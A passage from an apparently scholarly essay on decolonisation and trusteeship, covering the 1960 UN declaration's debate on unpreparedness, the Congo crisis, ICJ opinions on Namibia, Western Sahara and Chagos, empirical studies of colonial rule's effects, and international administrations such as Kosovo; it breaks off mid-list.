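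Australia had argued earlier in the debate that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase, and that eastern New Guinea was an especially hard case because of its terrain. Belgium, France, Spain and South Africa had defended their records. New Zealand had made much the same argument as Australia but voted for the declaration. The Netherlands, which still governed western New Guinea, also voted for it.

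### Irrelevant, or merely no pretext?

The delegates disagreed about whether a colonial power could delay independence for peoples who really were unprepared. None defended inventing unpreparedness as an excuse. Ormsby-Gore could accept the third paragraph because he took "pretext" to mean what one sponsor had called "fabricated grounds of unpreparedness". Under that reading, a colonial power could still wait if the shortage of trained people was genuine. Wadsworth feared that the paragraph could also be read more widely, to mean that preparation was "wholly irrelevant" to independence. He called preparation a matter of elementary prudence.

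The British reading is narrower than the wording. The paragraph refers to inadequate preparedness, not to false claims of it, and a true fact can also serve as a pretext. For example, a government that wants to keep a naval base may point to a real shortage of judges. At the least, then, the paragraph bars a ruler who has another motive for staying from citing real unpreparedness, and colonial governments usually had such a motive. Ormsby-Gore proposed no outside judge of these motives. He said that the people and the administering power should work out the timing together.

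The fifth paragraph supports the wider reading. It calls for "immediate steps" to transfer all powers to the peoples of the remaining territories "without any conditions or reservations", in accordance with their freely expressed will. A test of readiness would be such a condition. India's delegate drew this conclusion, saying that nothing could justify delay and that immediate steps might mean immediate independence. The Ethiopian delegate had said that the abolition of colonialism "can never be premature".

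Other supporters read the text more mildly. Canada's delegate said he voted for it on the understanding, confirmed by several sponsors, that it did not mean freeing every territory at once regardless of its readiness or its own wishes. According to Ormsby-Gore, some sponsors had also urged practical steps to prepare territories for independence. The Assembly plainly still thought preparation mattered. The next day it voted 81 to 0, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution on training local civil servants and technicians in the colonies, according to the United Nations' list of votes.

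The debate therefore best supports a position close to the wider reading. A colonial power still had a duty to prepare a people for independence, but its failure to do so gave it no right to stay once the people wanted it to go. Some governments that voted in favour had not accepted all of this.

Article 22 of the League's Covenant had used the same facts to justify tutelage over peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves". The third paragraph of the 1960 declaration rejects poor preparation as a reason to delay independence. It does not deny that some peoples are badly prepared, so the capacity premise could still be true of them. The change from "able" to "preparedness" also matters, because inability sounds like a fact about the people, while a lack of preparation may be the fault of whoever was supposed to prepare them. Poland's delegate made a similar point about the UN Charter, which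 speaks of peoples who have "not yet" attained full self-government. He argued that "not yet" made colonial rule provisional, and that by 1960 its time had run out.

The declaration contains both the intrinsic and instrumental readings of the slogan about good government and self-government. Its first paragraph calls foreign subjugation a denial of human rights, which would hold even if the ruler governed well, and also an obstacle to peace. The preamble adds that colonialism holds back economic and social development. The Dutch delegate denied that dependence necessarily impedes development. Britain and the Netherlands could contest such claims by citing their records, but the fifth paragraph covers every territory that was not yet independent, however well it was governed.

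### The Congo

Both sides in the debate had in mind the Congo, which had become independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. It had about 14 million people and, by the usual counts, between sixteen and thirty university graduates. Congolese held three of the nearly 5,000 senior posts in the administration. The army of about 25,000 men had no Congolese officers.

The soldiers mutinied within a week, largely because their commander had told them independence would change nothing for them. Belgium sent in troops without the Congolese government's consent. The mining province of Katanga then declared itself a separate state, with Belgian support. In early December, while delegates in New York were discussing colonialism, Congolese soldiers arrested Patrice Lumumba, whom the president had dismissed as prime minister in September.

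Supporters of a slower timetable could point to this collapse. Canada's delegate warned that history takes revenge when people interrupt it too recklessly, and said nobody needed to look far for examples. The Ethiopian delegate answered the argument for delay by blaming foreign intrigue for the trouble in new states. He added that politicians everywhere fight for power, some with money and others with tanks, and that nobody treats this as a reason to deny independence to older countries. If they had to choose, he said, colonised peoples would prefer "fighting in freedom to peace in slavery". The motto of Nkrumah's newspaper had expressed nearly the same thought.

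Poland and Yugoslavia blamed Belgium for the shortage of trained people. The Polish delegate said that colonial governments had deliberately held back the education of a local professional class, above all in the Congo. The evidence supports his claim that this education was held back, and largely supports his claim that this was deliberate. Belgium had provided more primary schooling than most colonial powers in Africa, but very little education beyond it. The colony's first university, Lovanium, opened only in 1954. Yet the Catholic Church had trained several hundred Congolese priests, which took many years of study, so Congolese could evidently complete a long education when it was offered to them.

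Belgium had no plan for handing over power either. When A. A. J. van Bilsen, a Belgian lecturer, proposed in 1955 to prepare the Congo for independence over thirty years, many of his countrymen thought him reckless. Belgium changed its policy after riots in the capital in January 1959, and a conference early in 1960 set a date for independence only five months away.

The Congo is therefore evidence for the capacity premise and against the tutelage premise. An army with Congolese officers would have had less cause to mutiny, and a government with more experienced officials would have depended less on the Belgians who fled. But Belgium had ruled for more than fifty years without training such officers and officials. If unpreparedness justified further rule, a trustee could prolong its rule by failing to prepare its wards for independence. This is the best argument for the declaration's third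 paragraph, and Poland's delegate came close to making it when he said that the damage done by colonialism called for its speediest abolition.

A defender of trusteeship could reply that a bad trustee should be replaced with a better one, as a court would do for a neglected child. In 1960 it was difficult to find a trustee that the Congolese would accept. The United Nations sent thousands of soldiers and civilian experts, but their role was to assist an independent state. It also seems unlikely that more Congolese graduates would have prevented the secession of Katanga, which depended on mining revenue and Belgian officers.

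### Whose independence, and what kind

The declaration leaves open which groups count as peoples. Its sixth paragraph condemns any attempt to break up "the national unity and the territorial integrity of a country". This usually meant that a whole colony became independent within the borders the colonial power had drawn. A province such as Katanga could not claim the same right.

Delegates used the sixth paragraph to press their own territorial claims. Indonesia had proposed it with western New Guinea in mind. It regarded the territory as Indonesian and accused the Dutch of misusing self-determination to keep it. The Dutch delegate could not see how a declaration for all peoples could exclude only the Papuans. Guatemala said nothing in the text affected its claim to Belize, then a British colony. Morocco's delegate denied that Mauritania was a real country, although it had become independent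 on 28 November, the day the debate opened.

Indonesia, a sponsor of the 1960 declaration, took over western New Guinea in 1963 and held a consultation there in 1969. Instead of letting the population of roughly 800,000 vote, it consulted about a thousand selected Papuans, who declared unanimously for Indonesia. Indonesian officials defended the method partly on the ground that most Papuans were too undeveloped for an ordinary ballot, although under the declaration's third paragraph unpreparedness was no reason to delay independence.

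Resolution 1541, which the Assembly adopted on 15 December 1960 by 69 votes to 2 with 21 abstentions, partly met Wadsworth's complaint about the single goal of independence. It recognised three ways for a territory to reach a full measure of self-government:

1. It can become an independent state.
2. It can enter free association with an independent state, which it must choose freely and can later leave or change.
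3. It can integrate with an independent state, on the basis of complete equality between the two peoples.

The third route, integration, was the one Césaire had wanted for Martinique. Unlike the first, it required a territory to have reached "an advanced stage of self-government", so that its people could make a responsible choice. Readiness therefore remained a condition for integration but not for independence. The difference makes sense because a people that becomes independent can still join another state later, whereas integration is hard to undo.

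Resolution 1541 also presumed that a colony was geographically separate from the country governing it. This definition covered overseas empires but excluded Estonia and Ukraine, as well as indigenous peoples in the Americas. Belgium had complained for years that the UN supervised overseas colonies but ignored subject peoples within other member states. Belgium had an obvious interest in saying so, but the declaration's phrase "all peoples" gives the complaint some force.

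### From recommendation to law

Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but Britain, France and the United States each had a veto there. *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (2008), a legal commentary with the same title as the declaration, says the choice of the Assembly was deliberate for this reason. The declaration gained legal weight mainly through the International Court of Justice, which gives advisory opinions when UN bodies ask for them. These opinions do not bind states either, but they carry authority as statements of existing law.

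The first such case concerned South West Africa, the former mandate that South Africa had refused to place under UN trusteeship. In 1950 the Court advised that the mandate had survived the League and that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, then sued South Africa for breaking the trust by imposing apartheid, its system of racial separation. In 1966, after six years and by the president's casting vote, the Court ruled that the two states had no legal right of their own to enforce South Africa's duties under the mandate. Only the League could have done so, and it no longer existed, so no state could enforce the Covenant's sacred trust in court.

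The General Assembly responded within months by declaring the mandate over, and in 1970 the Security Council called South Africa's presence illegal. The Court agreed in its Namibia opinion of 1971, by 13 votes to 2. It upheld the power to revoke a mandate, which Woolf had thought essential in 1920. It also held that Article 22 had to be read in light of later law, including Resolution 1514, and that the aim of the sacred trust was now the self-determination and independence of the peoples concerned.

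South Africa had offered evidence that its policy of separate development was meant to benefit the inhabitants. The Court said it did not need this evidence, because laws that deprived people of rights because of their race violated the Charter whatever their purpose. South Africa stayed in Namibia until the territory became independent in 1990.

The dispute over Western Sahara tested whether an old title to territory could override a people's wishes. Morocco and Mauritania said that the territory had belonged to them before Spain colonised it. In its opinion of October 1975 the Court found some historical ties, including the allegiance of certain tribes to the Moroccan sultan, but no sovereignty that could displace self-determination "through the free and genuine expression of the will of the peoples". The opinion weakened the argument that states such as Guatemala had hoped to base on the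 sixth paragraph. On the day it was published, King Hassan II of Morocco announced a mass march into the territory. Morocco later occupied most of it, and the referendum the United Nations planned for 1992 did not take place.

The Court addressed what had become law by the 1960s most fully when it considered the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean. Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It then removed about 1,500 to 2,000 islanders to make way for an American base on Diego Garcia. Britain argued that Mauritian ministers had agreed to the separation and that self-determination was not yet a rule of customary law in 1965.

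In February 2019 the Court rejected both arguments and advised, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had to end its administration as rapidly as possible. It would not treat the ministers' consent as a real agreement between states, because Britain still had authority over them. For a similar reason, English courts are suspicious of a trustee who buys from his own beneficiary. The Court also found that Resolution 1514, though a recommendation in form, stated a right that already existed in customary law. It relied partly on the vote, since none of the participating states, including the nine that abstained, had contested the right itself. Ormsby-Gore had told the Assembly that Britain wholeheartedly subscribed to self-determination.

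The Court did not ask in any of these three advisory opinions whether the people was ready to govern itself. It had more difficulty deciding who the people was. The right that Britain violated in 1965 belonged to the people of Mauritius as a whole, and the Court left the resettlement of the Chagossians to the General Assembly. Many Chagossians, especially in Britain, object that Mauritius and Britain have negotiated over their islands without them.

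In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would recognise Mauritian sovereignty over the Chagos Islands and leave Britain in control of Diego Garcia for 99 years. Santos (2026), in *Chagos Islands Deal Review*, says the treaty is signed but not in force. President Trump attacked the deal in January 2026. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the loss of American support to quarrels over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let the United States attack Iran from the island. The British Parliament has not passed the necessary legislation. Melley (2026), in *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands*, quotes the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, as saying in September that Britain "can't go ahead without American support". According to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos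 Plan* (2026), the treaty was still unratified in November, when the two prime ministers agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year.

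## Did foreign rule govern well and prepare peoples for independence?

The 1960 declaration said that poor preparation was no reason to delay independence, but it did not settle whether colonial powers had governed well or prepared anyone to take over. These are questions of fact, but nobody can observe the same country both with and without colonial rule. India fell far behind Britain under British rule, but China also fell far behind, and no European power ever governed most of it.

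Comparing colonies with countries that were never colonized does not isolate the effects of colonial rule, because Europeans chose where to go. In India, the British tended to annex land with more rain and less bare rock. If those districts are richer today, the rain may be the reason. Countries that stayed independent, such as Ethiopia and Thailand, had old monarchies strong enough to fight or bargain, and those monarchies shaped their later politics too.

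Economists therefore look for an accident, which they call an instrument, that made colonial rule more likely or longer in some places than in others and has no other connection with how those places are doing now. If places that had more colonial rule because of the accident later did worse than similar places, colonial rule is the likely cause. The method fails if the accident affected the outcome in some other way or hardly affected colonisation.

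### Wind, disease and income

The most favourable result for colonial rule comes from *Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2007), a study of 81 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Each extra century as a colony was associated with about 42 per cent higher income per head in 2000, and with lower infant mortality. The study also uses wind as an instrument for the length of colonial rule, because sailing ships needed a steady breeze and Europeans therefore found and colonised islands on windy routes earlier. Guam, on the Spanish route from Mexico to Manila, became a watering stop in the sixteenth century, while Spain largely ignored Pohnpei, in calmer waters. With this instrument, the income estimate is 67 per cent, though the difference between the two estimates is not statistically significant.

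Wind predicts the length of colonial rule only moderately well in this sample. The usual measure of an instrument's strength was 6, and economists generally want at least 10. Wind also brought traders and missionaries, who could have changed an island even without colonial rule. The dates of colonial rule matter for the tutelage premise. Islands that became colonies a century earlier had incomes about a third higher, but the year colonial rule ended made no significant difference. In their 2006 draft, Feyrer and Sacerdote found that only the colonial years after 1700 were associated with higher income.

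The larger difficulty is that, on many Atlantic islands, the people whose incomes the study measures descend mainly from settlers and enslaved Africans, not from the original inhabitants. Puerto Rico had perhaps 60,000 Taino inhabitants when Spanish colonisation began in 1505, and about 1,500 by 1530. Feyrer and Sacerdote acknowledge this, and accept that islanders may have lost more over the centuries than their successors gained. The successors' prosperity can hardly show that colonial rulers were good trustees for the people who died.

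The best-known study of colonial rule and income is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson. The paper argues that Europeans settled where they could survive and built courts and parliaments there that protected property, at first mainly their own. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, they set up governments designed to extract wealth, and later rulers kept these institutions. To estimate how institutions affect income, the paper uses the death rates of early Europeans as an instrument. Across 64 former colonies, these rates predict how safe property is from seizure today, which in turn predicts income. The paper estimates that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold.

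The death rates are the weak point. Albouy (2012), in a comment under the same title, found that 36 of the 64 countries had rates taken from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The figures also mixed death rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign. When he corrected for these problems, the estimates became unreliable. In a reply the same year, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson objected that he had dropped almost 60 per cent of the sample and coded military campaigns inconsistently. The three won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, but the dispute continued. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, relays an economist's complaint that the data could support almost any theory.

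The dispute has limited bearing on trusteeship because the study covers only former colonies. It compares kinds of colonial rule with one another, not with the absence of colonial rule. If Acemoglu and his colleagues are right, institutions were best in colonies where Europeans replaced or outnumbered the original inhabitants, and worse where a few officials governed a large native population, as trusteeship assumed.

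### British districts and princely states

India allows a more direct test of whether foreign rule benefited the governed, because the British ruled some districts themselves and left others to Indian princes. The princely states held 45 per cent of the land and 23 per cent of the people. The British controlled their defence and foreign policy, but the princes largely decided what to spend on schools and roads.

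Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed Indian states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, used these deaths to separate the effect of British rule from the quality of the land the British chose to annex, since whether a ruler had an heir should be unrelated to the quality of his land. In a simple comparison, districts that had been under British rule have higher crop yields than those that had been under princes, and about as many schools and roads. After Iyer accounted for the British preference for good land, the difference in yields disappeared, and the British districts had fewer schools, health centres and roads.

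*The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) repeated the analysis with later censuses. The table gives its estimates of the difference between British and princely districts in the share of villages with each facility, in percentage points. A minus sign means that the share was lower in British districts.

| Facility | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
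| Primary health subcentre | −6.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Road | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

None of the gaps in the table is statistically significant after 1991, though the gaps in roads and middle schools were still sizeable in 2001. Iyer and Weir credit Indian programmes that aimed to bring schools, clinics and roads to every village. If they are right, elected Indian governments took about sixty years to remove a disadvantage that British rule had left.

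The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because only 20 districts had a ruler who died heirless in those years, and the British annexed 16 of them. The princes were also under British supervision, so the study compares two forms of colonial rule. A prince who governed very badly risked being removed by the British, but nobody could remove the British for governing badly. If that explains the result, the princely states benefited as much from an outside check on their rulers as from having Indian rulers. In other research summarised by Iyer and Weir, the districts Britain governed directly had more private investment and less inequality of caste and land.

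British rule also varied across India. In Bengal and some other regions, the government made landlords responsible for the land tax, while elsewhere it dealt with cultivators or villages. From 1988 to 2011, yields of the main crops were still about 20 per cent higher in districts where landlords had not been responsible for the tax. That figure comes from a simple comparison, and the difference is not statistically significant when Iyer and Weir use an instrumental variable.

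### Before and after independence

Another approach is to compare each country with itself over time. Lee and Paine (2017), in *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?*, followed countries that left West European empires between 1945 and 1989. They measured democracy, internal war, government revenue and income per head, and controlled for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends.

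The average democracy score, on an index from 0 to 1, doubled from 0.15 five years before independence to 0.30 at independence, then slipped to 0.28 over the next ten years. Internal war, revenue and income showed no systematic change. Colonial powers may have timed their departures to suit conditions in each colony, so Lee and Paine also looked at colonies where local events hardly affected the date of independence. One group was the thirteen larger French colonies in Africa that became independent in 1960, largely because the Algerian war had caused turmoil in French politics. The results were similar.

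On average, independence brought neither the decay that officials had predicted nor the rapid improvement that nationalists had expected. If trustees had governed far better than their successors, these figures should have worsened after the trustees left.

The finding is weaker on income than it looks. The estimated effect is close to zero, but the margin of error would allow a gain or loss of about one per cent a year, which adds up to a large difference over a generation. The average also covers both countries that collapsed and countries that did well. A defender of empire can add that the benefits of colonial rule outlasted it, because new states kept using the courts and offices the colonial power had built. Lee and Paine cannot rule this out because they study only countries that were colonised.

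### Famine in Bengal

Famine tests the accountability premise more directly, because a government can usually prevent mass starvation if it has a strong reason to. In 1943 probably two to three million people died in Bengal. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports. British officials had removed rice and boats from the coastal districts to keep them from an invading army, and in October 1942 a cyclone struck the west of the province. War spending pushed up prices, and other provinces blocked grain exports. The government never declared a famine under its own relief code, though doing so would have obliged it to act. The War Cabinet in London sent some grain but refused much of what officials in India asked for, because it wanted the ships for other purposes.

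The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal's food supply in the famine year of 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. In his account, people starved because food prices rose far beyond what farm labourers and fishermen earned. Critics such as the historian Mark Tauger reply that the crop statistics were poor and missed much of the damage from a rice fungus, so the shortage was real. On either account, the government could have brought in more food or got what there was to the people who could not buy it.

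Sen later claimed more generally that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a reasonably free press. Governments learn from newspapers that people are starving, and voters punish ministers who do nothing. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned paper in Calcutta, published photographs of people dying in Bengal and embarrassed the authorities. But no Indian voter could remove the War Cabinet. Independent India has had severe droughts, but no famine on the scale of 1943.

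Sen's claim has met several objections:

- Some scholars think enough people died in Bihar in 1966–67 to count as a famine, in a country with elections and a free press. Malawi had an elected government when hundreds or more starved in 2002.
- Bangladesh held elections in 1973 and had a large famine in 1974. Defenders of Sen answer that its democracy was barely functioning, but the claim becomes hard to test if every failure disqualifies the democracy.
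- Colonial India largely avoided major famine between about 1908 and 1943, with relief codes and railways but without democracy.
- Bengal itself had an elected ministry in 1943, though only a minority of adults could vote and the British governor had forced out its previous leader that March.
- Elections do much less about everyday hunger. Sen himself, with Jean Drèze, pointed out that ordinary undernourishment and disease killed more people in India than in China.

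These objections do not refute the weaker claim that large famines are rare where the people at risk can vote out the government. That claim counts against trustees, because even a conscientious trustee may prevent famine for decades and then stop when a war gives him other priorities. But it favours accountable government, which independence alone does not provide. China's own rulers presided over the famine of 1959–61, which killed perhaps thirty million people.

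### Elections and schools

Most colonies got some practice in voting. Lee and Paine (2024), in *Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship*, count 107 countries that gained independence from a Western power, and all but eight held at least one national election under colonial rule. The countries differed mainly in how long they had held elections and how much those elections decided.

| Elections under colonial rule | Examples | Usual result after independence |
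|---|---|---|
| Several decades of at least some competition | India, Jamaica | Lasting democracy |
| Only shortly before independence, or for assemblies with little power | Uganda, Ivory Coast, Malaysia | A military coup, or a ruling party that kept itself in office |
| None of any consequence | Angola, Kuwait | Lasting rule by former rebels or by a monarch |

Long experience with elections seems to protect democracy by strengthening political parties. Politicians who had fought elections for decades built parties that could survive a defeat, and these made it harder for soldiers or a president to seize power. Wilkinson and Onorato's *Colonial Democratic Legacies* also connects long electoral experience before independence with the survival of democracy after it.

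This is the best evidence for the tutelage premise, but the trustee deserves less credit than it first suggests. In India and Jamaica, early elections came about because an English-speaking middle class lobbied for them. Elsewhere, white settlers secured elections, often only for themselves. After 1945, governments extended the vote because they feared revolt, though dictatorships such as Portugal's refused. The figures on democracy before independence suggest that most colonial powers began serious training in self-government only when they were preparing to leave.

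The early elections may not have caused democracy to last. A colony with an organised and educated middle class was more likely to secure elections early, and more likely to keep a democracy afterwards whatever its rulers had done. India gave every adult the vote when fewer than one in five Indians could read, which partly counters the fear that unschooled voters cannot sustain democracy.

That literacy rate is evidence about tutelage. On the islands Feyrer and Sacerdote studied, churches ran nearly all the schools until the twentieth century. In India only about half of villages had a primary school in 1961, fourteen years after the British left, and 88 per cent had one by 2011. Some of that increase would have come under any government, since schooling spread almost everywhere in those years.

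Judging by Lee and Paine's evidence, another decade of foreign rule would probably have helped a colony in 1960 only if the coloniser had used it to let people choose governments with real power. Portugal kept Angola until 1975 without allowing this, and Belgium had allowed almost none of it in half a century of ruling the Congo.

### Gilley's defence of colonial rule

*The Case for Colonialism*, by the American political scientist Gilley (2017), is the best-known recent defence of the claim that colonial rule benefited the people under it. After *Third World Quarterly* published the article that September, thousands of academics signed petitions for its retraction and fifteen of the journal's thirty-four board members resigned. The journal withdrew the article after threats of violence against the editor.

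Gilley's argument is strongest on method. Anyone who says that colonial rule did harm has to say what would have happened without it, and many critics never do. Some fault colonial governments both for building too much of a state and for building too little. Gilley wants historians to compare the violence of colonial rule with the violence it replaced, including slave-raiding, which colonial governments suppressed. He also argues that millions of people accepted colonial rule, and his evidence is that they moved into colonial territory, sent their children to colonial schools and joined colonial armies. He adds that a few officials and soldiers could not have governed so many people without that acceptance.

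His main example of what followed is Guinea-Bissau. Rice production there quadrupled under Portugal to a peak of 182,000 tons, then fell to about 80,000 by 1980. Life expectancy rose by 0.73 years annually in the late colonial period and has risen by 0.3 years annually since. He proposes that weak states copy colonial methods of government, or invite Western countries to run some of their institutions, though only with the consent of the governed.

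Guinea-Bissau suffered badly after independence, but an eleven-year war that began in 1963 had also done much to wreck its farming, and the war went on because Portugal would not leave. Portugal had allowed no meaningful elections, and colonies ruled that way usually became dictatorships. Guinea-Bissau's troubles are at least as strong evidence that Portugal prepared it poorly for independence as that its later rulers governed badly.

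Replying to Gilley in Good Authority, the political scientist Brandon Kendhammer argued that colonial governments in Africa took far more in tax from farmers and workers than they spent on public services. He also cited *Colonialism and Economic Development in Africa* (2012), which bears on Gilley's challenge about alternatives. In it, Heldring and Robinson divide African colonies into those built on an existing centralised state, those with white settlers, and the rest, and consider how each type would probably have developed without colonial rule. They conclude that it probably held back development in all three. This conclusion depends on judgements about what would otherwise have happened, such as how soon independent African states would have acquired railways and modern medicine through trade.

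In *The Case for Colonialism: A Response to My Critics* (2021), Gilley praises Heldring and Robinson's work as a rigorous counterargument. He also admits that the few works he had cited for the benefits of colonial rule were "clearly insufficient", and points to a later bibliography of more than 500 works. He does not claim that the bibliography is balanced, so its length does not show where most of the evidence lies. Some of his corrections to his critics are fair. Kendhammer wrote that Central Africa lost up to a third of its people early in colonial rule, and Gilley traces the figure to population estimates that were little better than guesses. He also points out that a study Kendhammer cited on living standards found rising real wages in every British African colony it covered.

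Other parts of the reply are weaker. Gilley cites the island study as evidence about the colonial world as a whole, but he defines colonialism as rule by six European powers from the early nineteenth century, and much of the islands' colonial history is earlier or Spanish. He argues that if colonial rule caused poverty, Ethiopia ought to be Africa's economic miracle. But Thailand, which is also on his list of countries without a significant colonial history, is far richer than Burma, Cambodia and Laos, which Britain and France ruled. He leaves out the Congo Free State because it was King Leopold II's private possession and not a Belgian colony. Leopold's forced labour regime there killed a great many people, and a history of trusteeship has to include it because European governments had recognised the state partly on his promise to protect Africans.

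His evidence of acceptance shows less than he claims. A parent who sends a child to the only school in the district has accepted the school but may still want a different government. Gandhi had concluded from the same small number of British officials that Indians could end British rule if they stopped working for it.

### What the evidence can decide

None of these studies shows that colonial rule was generally better or worse than what each people would have had without it. Even a favorable average would not establish the benefit premise, because a trustee who rules without consent should be able to show that the particular people it governs is better off under its rule. The research gives little support for assuming this in advance, because the results depend heavily on who ruled, how they ruled, and whether anyone could stop them.

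Someone who holds the instrumental reading of the slogan would expect roughly this, and Bengal in 1943 is strong evidence for that reading. But anyone who cites famine deaths against the British has to take the island incomes seriously too. None of these figures can settle whether the intrinsic reading is right, because it would reject even a foreign government with an excellent record.

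## Who decides when a people is ready? International administrations since 1960

In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that unpreparedness was no excuse for delaying independence. In June 1999 the Security Council made the United Nations the government of Kosovo, and three years later the UN's chief official there announced standards that Kosovo would have to meet before anyone discussed its independence. The UN also governed East Timor from 1999 to 2002. Foreign diplomats have had the power to make laws for Bosnia since 1997. In November 2025 the Security Council approved a board under President Trump to administer Gaza.

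Official documents avoid the word "trusteeship" for these arrangements, but under each one outsiders claim to govern a people for its own good until it can manage alone. Someone therefore has to decide when the people is ready, and someone has to assess how the outsiders govern.

### Proposals to bring trusteeship back

By the early 1990s civil war had left Somalia and several other states without a working government. Gerald Helman, a retired American diplomat, and Steven Ratner, an international lawyer, proposed in "Saving Failed States" (1992) that the UN should act as conservator for such countries. In American law, a conservator manages the affairs of an adult who has lost the ability to do so. Under their proposal, the UN could advise a weak government, take over functions the government delegated, or govern directly where no government was left.

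The comparison with an adult who needs a conservator suits an independent state better than the old comparison with a child, because the adult was once competent and may recover. But a court appoints a conservator after hearing evidence and can dismiss him, and no court has that power over the UN. Article 78 of the UN Charter was also a legal obstacle. Under it, member states cannot be placed under trusteeship, because relations between members rest on "sovereign equality", and Somalia had been a member since 1960.

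A decade later, Fearon and Laitin (2004) argued in *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* that a new kind of trusteeship had already arrived. This "neotrusteeship" differs from the old empires in three ways: a jumble of states, international bodies and charities governs, they usually seek a legal mandate, and they aim to leave as soon as they can. Fearon and Laitin thought the approach had worked better in the 1990s than most people realised.

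Fearon and Laitin were less happy about accountability. The Trusteeship Council had supervised the old trust powers, but it was unclear who supervised the new ones. In 2002 the United States demanded that its soldiers on UN missions be exempt from the International Criminal Court. Fearon and Laitin saw that such demands succeed because nobody has to volunteer to rebuild a collapsed state, and closer scrutiny means fewer volunteers. The League's mandatories had put up with questions from Geneva because they wanted their territories, whereas a reluctant trustee can refuse to serve.

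They proposed that the leading state report to General Assembly committees, with investigators who could expose abuses but not prosecute them. They found a rough precedent in Georgia, where the Security Council distrusted the Russian-led peacekeepers and sent observers to watch them, though the observers depended on those same peacekeepers for protection.

Fearon and Laitin also noticed that a local leader protected by foreign troops may avoid building a competent police force, because success would send the troops home. Krasner's *The Hole in the Whole* (2004) described almost the opposite danger, that leaders who know the foreigners will soon leave spend their time securing support within their own ethnic group for afterward. Both can be right, because local leaders have a reason to perform badly when departure depends on performance and a reason to wait when it depends on a date.

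Fearon and Laitin suggested gradually making the country pay for its own peacekeepers, so that its leaders would want them to leave. They pointed out that Somaliland and Puntland, two self-governing parts of Somalia that no state recognised, were ineligible for international aid but ran effective governments, funded largely by taxes on the camel and goat trade. The example fits their argument about taxes, but it is awkward for neotrusteeship because neither place had a trustee.

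Krasner did not expect open trusteeship to return, because powerful states would not want the obligation and weaker ones would see it as colonialism. He preferred shared sovereignty, in which a recognised government signs an agreement that lets outsiders run part of the state indefinitely. Sierra Leone, for instance, made a treaty with the UN to set up a war crimes court with both local and foreign judges. *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, by John Ciorciari, places such arrangements between ordinary technical advice and full international administration.

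Consent makes shared sovereignty easier to defend, but the consent comes from whoever holds office. One of Krasner's historical examples is the council of foreign creditors that took control of several Ottoman taxes in 1881, after the empire stopped paying its debts. The sultan agreed to this without consulting the taxpayers. The economist Raghuram Rajan's proposal comes closer to popular consent. He suggested that voters in a failed state could elect a foreigner to govern them for a fixed term, choosing among candidates who had campaigned for the job.

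In the abstract of a companion article, *Sharing Sovereignty*, Krasner accepted that some countries might still need trusteeship, "almost certainly de facto rather than de jure". De facto trusteeship would be harder to defend than the open kind, because an unacknowledged trust has no Trusteeship Council and no procedure for petitions.

### Bain's objection

William Bain, a scholar of international relations, thinks better design cannot rescue trusteeship. His *In Praise of Folly* (2006) distinguishes a contract, which both sides agree to, from a trust, in which one side decides for the other. He argues that a trust between equals is objectionable because it is coercive and rules out consent. Defenders of international administration say they are protecting human rights, but they do so by suspending the principle that nobody should be coerced without their consent. Bain also accuses them of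 corrupting the language, because they describe what people used to call subjection to alien rule as the promotion of human rights.

Bain's earlier book, *Between Anarchy and Society*, traced the same good intentions from the Berlin Conference to the UN missions of the 1990s. Lang (2004), in a review with the same title, found the history so sympathetic that its final condemnation came as a surprise. Bain concludes that we owe people respect for their dignity "because they are human", not because respecting it brings peace or wealth. He thus applies the intrinsic reading of "good government is no substitute for self-government" to the United Nations.

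Bain might not want to exclude an arrangement in which a people votes to have outsiders govern it for two years. His distinction leaves room for this, since the arrangement looks more like a contract than a trust, even though the outsiders have full powers in the meantime. An emergency may also justify taking over. A paramedic who treats an unconscious stranger does not deny that the stranger is her equal, but she has to ask for consent once the stranger wakes up. A people can usually answer as soon as someone organises a vote, so on this view the outsiders have only a short time before they need consent.

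### Kosovo: standards before status

Serbian forces drove about 850,000 ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo in the spring of 1999, most of them after NATO began bombing Serbia. In June Serbia withdrew its army and police from the province. Security Council Resolution 1244 set up a UN mission, UNMIK, to govern Kosovo, and left the question of independence for later.

The first regulation issued by UNMIK, the UN mission in Kosovo, gave it all legislative and executive authority, including control of the courts. The head of the mission, the Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General, exercised these powers and could appoint or remove any official or judge. A regulation of 2000 made UNMIK and its staff immune from local courts. UNMIK created an ombudsperson to hear complaints against it, and the first, the Polish lawyer Marek Nowicki, said in 2002 that UN rule had removed Kosovo's people from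 the international protection of human rights. In 2006 UNMIK ended the ombudsperson's authority over the mission and gave the role to a panel that could only give advice. The panel found that UNMIK had violated the rights of Roma families by leaving them for years in camps contaminated with lead. It recommended compensation, but the UN did not pay it.

UN officials told Fearon and Laitin that the administration had no stated end goal. Any local party that signed a clear agreement on Kosovo's status would face a revolt by its own radicals, so everyone was supposed to keep their "eyes off 'final status'". In April 2002 the Special Representative, Michael Steiner, replaced this silence with a policy that he called "standards before status". The standards covered eight areas:

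1. working democratic institutions;
2. the rule of law;
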